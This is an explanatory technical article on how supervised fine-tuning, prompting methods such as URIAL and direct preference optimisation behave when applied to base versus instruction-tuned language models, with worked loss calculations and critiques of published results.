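# Comparing alignment methods for base and instruction-tuned language models

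## Base models, instruction-tuned models and the training between them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually build one in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to continue ordinary text, such as web pages, books and code. The result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, or instruct model, which answers requests. Many developers publish both versions.

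Anyone who wants to train an open model further has to choose between starting from the base version and the instruction-tuned one. The purpose of this training is often alignment, which Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines as shaping a model's behaviour to match stated human goals and constraints. An instruction-tuned model already answers well, but its developer may never have disclosed the training behind those answers, and further training can undo some of it. A base model has no such behaviour to lose, so the new training has to supply all of it.

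### Completing text and answering requests

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Given some text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining needs no human labels because the source text already contains the correct next token. Each update makes that token slightly more probable. Developers put a special end-of-sequence token after each training document, and when the model generates that token, the software stops.

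*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, illustrates the difference between base and instruction-tuned models with a question about the capital of France. A base model may continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because that is a plausible continuation of the text. An instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

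He also prints real outputs from two models. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models gave the right name, and most of the visible difference is in what followed it and whether the text ended.

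### Chat templates

That ending depends on the chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who each message is from and where it ends. An instruct model receives every request in this format. Lambert describes three usual roles: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The software wraps the user's message in its markers and then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes its answer after that marker and closes the turn with an end-of-answer token.

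Models acquire this habit in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example requests and answers. Developers put every example into the template and normally compute the training error only on the answer, so that the model learns to write replies rather than predict questions. To show the change, Lambert suggests training the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on a small set of human-written answers and printing its output every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces broken role markers. A few hundred steps later, it gives short answers to the same prompts and ends them properly.

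Templates differ between model families. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists a different format for each of five instruct models, from Qwen, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and DeepSeek; one consists of little more than the words "User" and "Assistant" with colons. A base model generally comes without a template, so whoever trains it must supply one. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a new preference-optimisation method, uses the official template of each base model's instruct version.

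### The usual sequence of training

The order of training stages that most later work assumes comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. According to Lambert, OpenAI began with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples. It then collected human judgements about which answers were better, on about 33,000 prompts, and trained a separate reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, it ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring answers more probable. Türkoğlu cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built on, so the two stages together used less than 2 per cent as much computation as pretraining.

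Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, removed the reward model. It trains directly on preference pairs, each a request with a better and a worse answer, and measures change against a frozen copy of the starting model. By late 2024 the open recipe had become the three stages of Tülu 3: SFT on about a million examples, preference optimisation on about a million pairs, and a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. In the last stage, a program checks the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, without using a model of human preferences. In Lambert's rough division, SFT teaches format, preference optimisation teaches style, and verifiable rewards teach skills that a program can check.

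Later recipes use the same stages in different orders. DeepSeek R1 went through reinforcement learning, then SFT on about 800,000 samples, then reinforcement learning again. For several 2026 models, developers trained a group of specialist models and then distilled them into one. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a further alignment stage. Two models labelled "instruct" may therefore have been trained very differently.

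Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest public record of a model's training in *Olmo 3*, releasing the data and checkpoints from every stage. They pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, trained it on another 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining"), and then extended it to long documents. From this base they trained an instruct model and a reasoning model, each with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They also trained a third line of models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT.

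### Three starting points under two names

In papers that compare "base" with "instruct" models, "base" usually means a pretrained model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The most influential example is *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced a variant of DPO that needs no frozen reference model and tested it under two setups called Base and Instruct. For Base, Meng et al. gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B one pass of SFT on UltraChat-200k, a public collection of chat dialogues, before preference optimisation. For Instruct, they used the chat versions that Meta and Mistral had released. Both setups therefore start from models that already follow instructions, but they differ in who did the earlier training, how much of it there was, and whether outsiders can inspect it.

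| Starting point | Example | What outsiders know about its training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | Llama-3-8B; Olmo 3 7B Base | Everything for Olmo 3; for Llama 3 the weights but not the training data |
| Base model with the experimenters' own SFT | Llama-3-8B after SFT on UltraChat-200k | The SFT stage exactly; pretraining only as far as the base model's developer disclosed it |
| Released instruct model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct; Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Little about post-training, which may include preference optimisation; Olmo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 are exceptions |

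Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that they could not tell whether the released models had received SFT alone or the full RLHF pipeline, and that they call them "SFT models" for simplicity. An experimenter who applies preference optimisation to such a model therefore cannot tell whether it is the model's first round or its second.

The naming has become looser since. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) adopts the Base and Instruct setups unchanged. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) lists Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B as its "base models" but starts from the versions trained on UltraChat. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses the same checkpoint that Meng and colleagues published for their Base setup but calls it "instruction-tuned". That label is more accurate, but a reader who relies on the papers' labels would count the same model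 as both base and instruction-tuned.

Fewer experiments apply preference training directly to a raw base model. Meng and colleagues' comparison includes ORPO, a method designed partly to make the SFT stage unnecessary. They still started ORPO from the SFT checkpoint, and report that it did better from there than from the base model.

Base models are also less raw than they used to be. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining of Olmo 3 to prepare the base model for later training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, as a comparatively clean base model because newer ones, such as Llama or Mistral, may have been trained on the output of other language models. The *SLIME* experiments were meant to start strictly from pretrained checkpoints, yet *SLIME* attributes a difference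 in learning rates to the Qwen3 checkpoint having already been tuned for reasoning and instructions. If that is right, the Qwen3 runs did not start from a raw base model. For some models, such as Qwen3 32B, the base and instruction-tuned versions cannot be compared because the developer never released the base.

### What else changes with the starting model

If the method and data stay fixed, how does the result depend on the starting model, and does an answer found in English hold in other languages?

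Researchers mostly measure the result as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred to a fixed baseline model's. An LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores other models' answers, usually decides which answer is better. On AlpacaEval 2, a widely used test of 805 questions, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The test also has a length-controlled win rate, which is meant to keep long answers from winning by length alone.

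By that measure, Meng and colleagues found that DPO raised Llama-3-8B with UltraChat SFT from 6.2 to 18.2 per cent, a gain of 12.0 points, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 26.0 to 40.3, a gain of 14.3. The experiment was designed to rank methods within each setup, and too much else differed between the two setups to attribute the slightly larger gain to the starting model. The same confounds recur across the literature.

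**Data.** In the Base setup, Meng and colleagues took the preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. In the Instruct setup, they kept the prompts but sampled five new answers to each from the instruct model itself, and a small ranking model picked the best and the worst. Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data. Meng and colleagues credit the higher Instruct scores to both better starting models and better preference data, but their design does not separate the two. *Finding the Sweet Spot* comes closer to a fair test because it samples new answers from the starting model in both setups. Each model still writes its own answers, so the setups share a recipe but not the same pairs. Using identical pairs in both would mean giving up the shared recipe.

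One pass over UltraChat-200k is a small amount of instruction tuning. Tülu 3, whose figures are public, was trained on about a million SFT examples and as many preference pairs before reinforcement learning. A gap between "base" and "instruct" models may therefore reflect how much post-training each received, and a longer SFT stage for the base model might close much of it.

The **learning rate** sets the size of each update to the weights, and the best value depends on where training starts. After a search, Meng and colleagues chose 6 × 10⁻⁷ for their own method on Llama-3 in the Base setup and 1 × 10⁻⁶ in the Instruct setup. A shared rate may suit one starting model and handicap the other, but with separate rates the runs differ in more than their starting point. Tuning the rate separately for each model, with equal effort, still seems better. Some experiments, including those in *SLIME*,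 also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A rate that works for LoRA may not work for full training.

Researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison of base and instruct models should use the instruct models' chat templates. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave both kinds of model identical prompts, acknowledged that this could disadvantage the instruct models, and retested 21 of them with questions in their own templates. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends leaving the template out so that both kinds of model receive plain text. Its evidence is a 1 to 3 per cent improvement in detecting which models are related, which does not measure the quality of their answers. But the template does not reliably improve answers either. On 200 mathematics questions, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical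 Areas* (2026) found that applying it lowered accuracy for all six models tested. Ettinger and colleagues point to earlier work in which repairing the prompt template brought more improvement than the reinforcement learning under study. With effects of that size, a comparison that reports only one format is hard to trust.

Published series of checkpoints from successive training stages remove some of these difficulties. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several, including OLMo 2, which comes in four sizes from one to 32 billion parameters, with separate releases after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. Someone who applies the same new training to each checkpoint in a series knows exactly how the starting points differ. The older Zephyr model, whose recipe the SimPO team copied for its Base setup, has a shorter series of this kind.

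Even with open checkpoints, base and instruction-tuned models are harder to compare in languages other than English. About 40 mostly English-speaking people supplied the human feedback for InstructGPT, and Türkoğlu notes that its training data were almost entirely English. A model post-trained mostly in English can be thoroughly instruction-tuned in that language but remain much closer to a base model in Czech or Swahili. Text in other languages also tends to take more tokens for the same content, which, Barolo observes, makes models less efficient and less reliable in those languages. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, both the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 405B supplied English texts, but neither produced viable Czech.

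## Supervised fine-tuning and how much of it a prompt can replace

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token prediction of pretraining but counts only the errors in the answer. Training reduces this quantity, the loss:

L = −Σₜ mₜ · ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t in the request and answer taken together. The mask mₜ is 0 for every token of the request and 1 for every token of the answer, including the end-of-answer token. The model still takes the request as input, so the request affects every prediction. At each position the model is given the earlier tokens of the training example, even where it would have generated different ones.

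Suppose a training example pairs a question about the capital of Australia with the answer "It is Canberra." The table shows the loss, −ln p, for invented values of p, the probability the model gives the correct token. The push, 1 − p, is how strongly the update raises that token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes p. It comes from differentiating the loss with respect to the logit.

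| Answer token | Base model: p | Loss | Push | Instruct model: p | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| is | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| end of answer | 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 11.91 | 2.88 | | 2.38 | 0.98 |

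The base model already assigns "Canberra" a high probability, but it does not reliably reply to a question or stop after the answer, so the first and last tokens receive more than two thirds of the total push. The instruct model already does both. Nearly all of its push falls on "It", because it would normally have begun "The capital of Australia is". Training on this example therefore mostly changes how the instruct model opens its answer. That is useful if the new data are better than the model's existing responses. If they are only terser, training replaces a style that the developer worked on with a plainer one.

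Measurements on real models are broadly similar to the invented ones. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests, always writing its most probable token. At each position, they checked how the base model ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked it first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in the top three at 92.2 per cent. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry". The two models mostly agreed on the tokens that conveyed facts. They differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar figures.

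This test makes the base model look somewhat better than it is. At every position, the base model reads an answer that the chat model has begun, so each stylistic token the chat model wrote makes the next one easier to predict. The result shows that a base model can continue a good answer, but not that it would start one. A small share of tokens can also matter a lot. In a 300-token solution to a mathematics problem, 5 per cent is 15 tokens, and a single wrong operator is enough to make the solution incorrect.

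### When improbable tokens are worth learning

The ordinary loss pushes hardest on improbable tokens, whether they are worth learning or are mistakes in the data. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested losses that give these tokens less weight. Their main alternative replaces −ln p with −p, so that training maximises the average probability of the correct token instead of the average logarithm. The push becomes p(1 − p), so training mainly strengthens tokens that were already fairly likely and has little effect on improbable ones. In the Canberra example, the base model's push on "Canberra" falls from 0.40 to 0.24, on "It" from 0.98 to 0.02, and on the end-of-answer token from almost 1 to 0.001.

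Both losses belong to the family (1 − p^α)/α, whose push is p^α(1 − p). Setting α to 1 gives −p plus a constant, and the limit as α approaches 0 is −ln p. Between these values, a larger α discounts improbable tokens more strongly.

Which loss works better depends on how well the starting model already predicts the training answers. Li and colleagues measured this as the average probability the base model gives to the training tokens. It was about 0.8 for worked mathematics solutions, between 0.50 and 0.59 for medical reasoning, and between 0.01 and 0.07 for puzzles that require reading words drawn in text characters.

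| Task and base model | Before SFT | SFT with −ln p | SFT with −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Drawn-word puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Seven low-resource languages, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Seven low-resource languages, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |

In mathematics, the −p loss scored highest on all four models tested. Li and colleagues also tried a cruder fix that did about as well. They kept the ordinary loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 38.2%. Training a smaller model on only the most probable tenth of the tokens also beat ordinary SFT. So the improbable tokens in these solutions hurt training, presumably because a worked solution contains many arbitrary choices of wording that a strong model gains nothing from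 copying.

The results for low-resource languages were the opposite. Li and colleagues trained two models on 95,000 instruction examples in Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and tested them on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual set of hard multiple-choice questions. The ordinary loss beat −p in every language on both models, though only by 13.1 to 12.9 for Qwen in Wolof. In Telugu, Llama scored 2.5 per cent after training with −p, down from 5.0 without training. Most of these questions have ten options, so guessing would score roughly 10 per cent, and the untrained models scored below that. Some of the gain from SFT therefore probably comes from learning to give a readable answer at all, which requires the kind of improbable token that −p neglects.

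Li and colleagues also report that the preference between the two losses shifts with model size. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 140,000 general instruction examples with each loss and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2. After correction for length, the −p version won 41.0 per cent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6 at 7 billion and 57.5 at 14 billion. The learning rate also changed, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ at 3 billion to 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 7 billion and 1 × 10⁻⁶ at 14 billion, although they describe the sweep as varying only model size. The trend is therefore consistent with their account but doesn't show that model size alone caused the shift.

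Another of their experiments suggests that model strength is only part of the explanation. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 82 per cent before training. With correct labels, ordinary SFT raised the score to 95.0 and −p raised it to 93.4. After Li and colleagues corrupted some of the labels, ordinary SFT lowered it to 27.0, while −p still raised it to 91.6. The model and the questions were the same in both runs, but improbable tokens were less likely to be right in the second. A better rule might be to use −ln p when the labels are more reliable than the model's own predictions, and −p when they mostly are not. In a low-resource language, the instruction data are often noisy and the model is weak as well, so neither loss is a good fit.

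All of these runs started from base models. An instruct model trained on ordinary English requests would presumably sit near the strong end, where −p did better, and the same model trained on Wolof near the weak end. If so, the best loss would depend on the language as well as the starting model, but nobody has yet run the experiment with instruct models. Another risk of −p is that a raw base model may never learn to stop if the template is new to it, because the push on the end-of-answer token is only 0.001.

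### A thousand examples

If SFT mostly changes the format of a base model's responses, a small amount of it should have a large effect. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) generalizes this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use when it responds to people.

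To test it, they trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for writing prompts. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They chose varied requests but kept the answers uniform in style. They also added a new end-of-turn token, in case the base model had already learned another meaning for the existing one.

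People compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts and judged LIMA's equal or better in 65 per cent of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 43 per cent with GPT-4. LIMA also generally beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. In separate tests on a 7B model, more varied requests and better answers both helped, while more data of the same kind appeared to add little.

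These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so people preferred GPT-4 in 57 per cent of cases. The choice of prompts matters more for the hypothesis. The team wrote 230 of them and took the other 70 from Reddit, and many ask for advice, plans or creative writing. For such requests, a well-formed answer from a knowledgeable base model gives readers most of what they want. The result is therefore strong evidence that format takes little training to teach, but much weaker evidence that nothing else needs teaching.

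### Three examples and no training

Lin and colleagues took the argument further by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their method, URIAL, places the same system-level instruction and three example requests with answers before every new request, and the base model continues the pattern. Each example answer is deliberately written to open by acknowledging the question and giving some background, work through the points in detail, often as a list, and close with a summary and any safety warnings. Lin and colleagues found that with plainly written examples, readers often disliked the model's answers even when the facts were right.

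They scored responses to 1,000 requests from nine datasets on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy and depth. They report that the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B with this prompt matched or surpassed Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. Later work has been less favourable. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which URIAL trailed instruct models on standard benchmarks and depended heavily on the choice of examples and on how the software picked each token.

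Ponce and Etchegoyhen tested URIAL in Spanish, French and Basque. They translated the 1,000 requests into Spanish and French, had native speakers correct the translations, and used an existing Basque version. They compared a base model given only the request, the same model with URIAL, and the released instruct version. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average over helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. EuroLLM is a family of models built for European languages, and Latxa is a Llama 3.1 model adapted to Basque.

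| Model and language | Base, bare request | Base with URIAL | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 3.25 | 3.79 | 4.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 3.10 | 3.75 | 4.45 |
| EuroLLM 9B, English | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| EuroLLM 9B, Spanish | 3.13 | 4.09 | 4.46 |
| EuroLLM 9B, French | 3.06 | 4.12 | 4.43 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B, Basque | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 |
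| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, English | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

In English, the two larger base models average 3.62 with a bare request and 4.06 with URIAL, while their instruct versions average 4.45. The prompt thus closes about half of the gap between a base model and its instruct version, so much of the gap measured when both receive a bare request is due to the missing format.

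Ponce and Etchegoyhen conclude that prompting works less well outside English. They report that URIAL's score falls from 4.27 in English to 3.98 across the three languages, while the instruct models stay at 4.45. But 4.27 is the score of EuroLLM alone. The two models average 4.06 in English, so the drop is 0.08 instead of 0.29. In Spanish and French alone, URIAL averages 3.94, which is 0.12 below English. The appendix gives EuroLLM's English score with URIAL as 4.09, in a row identical to the Spanish one. This looks like a copying error, since the published average of 3.98 can only be reproduced with 4.27. If 4.09 were correct, the drop outside English would be even smaller.

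The gap between URIAL and the instruct model also does not widen consistently outside English. For Llama it narrows, from 0.77 in English to 0.68 in Spanish and 0.70 in French. For EuroLLM it widens, from 0.02 in English to 0.37 in Spanish and 0.31 in French, and about half of that increase comes from the instruct model scoring higher in those languages than in English. In Basque, the lowest-resource language of the four, the gap is 0.58. Without URIAL, the base model clearly does worse outside English, falling from 3.62 to 3.14 in Spanish and French. The prompt therefore adds more in those languages (0.80 points) than in English (0.44), and it adds a full point in Basque. Much of this improvement is quite basic. With a bare request, EuroLLM produced endless text or stray computer code for 19.1 per cent of the French requests and 15.2 per cent of the Spanish ones; with URIAL, it did so for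 about 2 per cent in each language.

The evidence is limited to four languages, three model families and one LLM judge, and differences of a tenth of a point between languages may come from the judge. Still, the data do not support the claim that prompting works noticeably worse outside English.

The model family makes a larger difference than the language. In English, URIAL brings EuroLLM 9B almost level with its instruct version but closes only a third of the gap for Llama 3.1 8B. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that preference training explains the difference, since the Llama instruct models had it and the EuroLLM ones did not. If so, a good prompt can replace much of SFT but little of the training that follows it. This remains a guess, because the comparison covers only two families, which also differ in their pretraining data. But it would help explain why URIAL did so well against the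 instruct models of 2023, some of which had received only SFT.

A prompt is a weaker substitute for SFT in small models. From models with 8–9 billion parameters to those with 1–2 billion, the average score falls by 0.72 points to 3.74 for the instruct versions, and by 1.23 points to 2.83 with URIAL. The small base models average 1.83 when given only the bare request. Stopping is a particular weakness with URIAL. Llama 3.2 1B ran on until it hit the length limit in 13.4 per cent of its English answers, while its instruct version never did. The three examples in the prompt evidently did not teach this small model to end an answer as reliably as SFT does.

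Three may also be too few. With 12 examples, URIAL's deficit against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in English shrank from 0.76 to 0.48, and EuroLLM slightly overtook its instruct version. In French, six worked best and brought EuroLLM within 0.06 points. More was not always better: in Spanish, 24 examples made the answers worse for both models, and on the smaller EuroLLM, which can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, they caused a collapse. The best number varied with model, size and language, so a prompt needs tuning much as training does, if more cheaply. (Safety scores moved differently from these averages, with a sharp fall for Llama in Spanish.)

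### Is the rest superficial too?

Scores for clarity and engagement measure the qualities that a prompt can supply. Tests on mathematics give less support to the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the style and formatting of answers stop improving after about 100 fine-tuning examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but accuracy keeps rising with more data, roughly as a power law. Based on an analysis of the errors, the paper attributes the further gains to better reasoning.

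*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial whatever a base model can gain from retraining only its last layer, which converts the model's internal state into token scores. This retraining was enough to match the aligned model on avoiding toxic output, but a gap remained on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models is stylistic, but argues that the difference in reasoning ability may not be.

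On the other side, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the critics were attacking a claim nobody had defined. Their replacement measures how much information it takes to adapt a model. Given a model's weights θ, the complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

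C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

A program here is a short script plus whatever it needs, such as a prompt, training examples or added weights. The hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

The measure is directly linked to the SFT loss because Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress prompts and training examples with the model itself. A token with probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits, which is its SFT loss in different units. The Canberra answer would take about 17 bits with the invented base model and between 3 and 4 with the instruct model. The more probable a text already is under the model, the fewer bits it takes.

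By this measure, a very short program can be enough to adapt a model. Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored below 30 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4. For English-to-French translation, half a kilobyte raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best scores on following precisely checkable instructions required about a megabyte. Prompts, including URIAL, worked best only for the shortest programs, where the gains were modest. Training examples worked better for longer programs, and LoRA weights for the longest.

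Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that a model can learn more than a few examples teach it, and their definition makes the target score explicit. They reject the last-layer test because it yields programs that are neither short nor accurate. Their response answers the critics fairly well on whether small adaptations work, but it leaves the hypothesis harder to refute because they decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count.

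Some of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own results also support the critics' view. With programs of any length they tried, the pretrained SmolLM3 3B scored at most 58.4 per cent on GSM8K, and the post-trained version at most 82.8 per cent. If post-training only made existing abilities easier to reach, a long enough program should have brought the pretrained model closer to the post-trained score. They note that both models' post-training included training data for these benchmarks, which could explain part of the advantage. They can also report only the shortest programs they found, so a better one may exist.

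One experiment separates form from reasoning more cleanly by training on incorrect reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on GSM8K solutions with realistic errors inserted. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy after SFT was 43.6 per cent with correct solutions and 13.8 per cent with only corrupted ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers then raised accuracy to about 60 per cent in both cases. Without any SFT, the same reinforcement learning reached only 35.0 per cent.

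Very little SFT was enough to make that difference. Eight three-line examples, all with false sums such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to 69.3 per cent after reinforcement learning, while eight with correct sums led to 60.9. There is no obvious reason why false sums should help, so this gap probably comes more from variation between runs than from the arithmetic. That also makes the apparent advantage of false sums over full correct solutions (60.7) doubtful. The increase from 35 to 60 or more is much larger, and it appeared with every kind of SFT that Misra and colleagues tried.

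For SFT, this is close to what Zhou and colleagues proposed. The model needed the layout of a worked solution, and eight incorrect examples were enough to provide it. Its accuracy came later, from reinforcement learning on more than 7,000 problems, which is also post-training. The hypothesis depends on whether reinforcement learning taught the model to reason or brought out an ability it already had, and results from one small model on one dataset are not enough to tell.

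## How preference optimisation depends on the starting model

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model answers to imitate, and preference optimisation also gives it answers to avoid. Each preference pair contains a better answer, called the chosen answer, and a worse one, called the rejected answer. DPO and several related methods measure progress relative to the starting model, so the result of training depends on which answers that model already gave higher probability.

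### From preferences to a loss

DPO builds on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a request x has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that only the gap between two rewards matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two answers have equal rewards, people choose each one half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, 73 per cent of people prefer the answer with the higher reward, and when they differ by 2, 88 per cent do.

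In the last stage of the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model supplies r, and developers train the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from giving one high-scoring answer to everything.

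*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows, in a four-step derivation, that a language model can be trained on the same objective without a reward model.

1. Write down the best possible model. The objective equals β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the second term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.
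2. Nobody can compute Z(x), because there are far too many possible answers. So solve for the reward instead: r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).
3. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers belong to the same request, so β ln Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels.
4. Replace π* with the model in training, π_θ, and maximise the probability of the recorded choices.

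For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, this gives the DPO loss:

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − ln(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

The expression inside σ is the margin. It is the difference between two implicit rewards, r̂(y) = β ln(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and the gradient is

∇L = −β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [ ∇ ln π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ ln π_θ(y_l|x) ]

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) makes this push strong when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order and weak when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor.

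At the first step, the model and its reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero. Every pair therefore has a weight of 0.5 and a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), whether the starting model already favours the chosen answer or strongly favours the rejected one.

### The same loss from two starting points

A constructed example shows the consequence. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of ln p over its tokens, which is the SFT loss with the sign reversed. Suppose β is 0.1 and training changes the log-probabilities of one pair of answers as follows.

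| Starting model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss | More probable answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw base | −60 → −58 | −40 → −44 | 0.6 | 0.44 | Rejected, by a factor of about 1.2 million (e¹⁴) |
| Instruct | −38 → −36 | −40 → −44 | 0.6 | 0.44 | Chosen, by a factor of about 3,000 (e⁸) |

In both rows the chosen answer gained 2 and the rejected answer lost 4, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 0.6 and the loss is −ln σ(0.6) ≈ 0.44. Someone watching only the loss would think the two runs had gone equally well, yet the base model still strongly favours the rejected answer. The reference model subtracts the starting point from the calculation, so DPO rewards improvement relative to that model and not a correct final order. (A real base model would not move by exactly the same amounts as an instruct model. The numbers only isolate the effect of the reference.)

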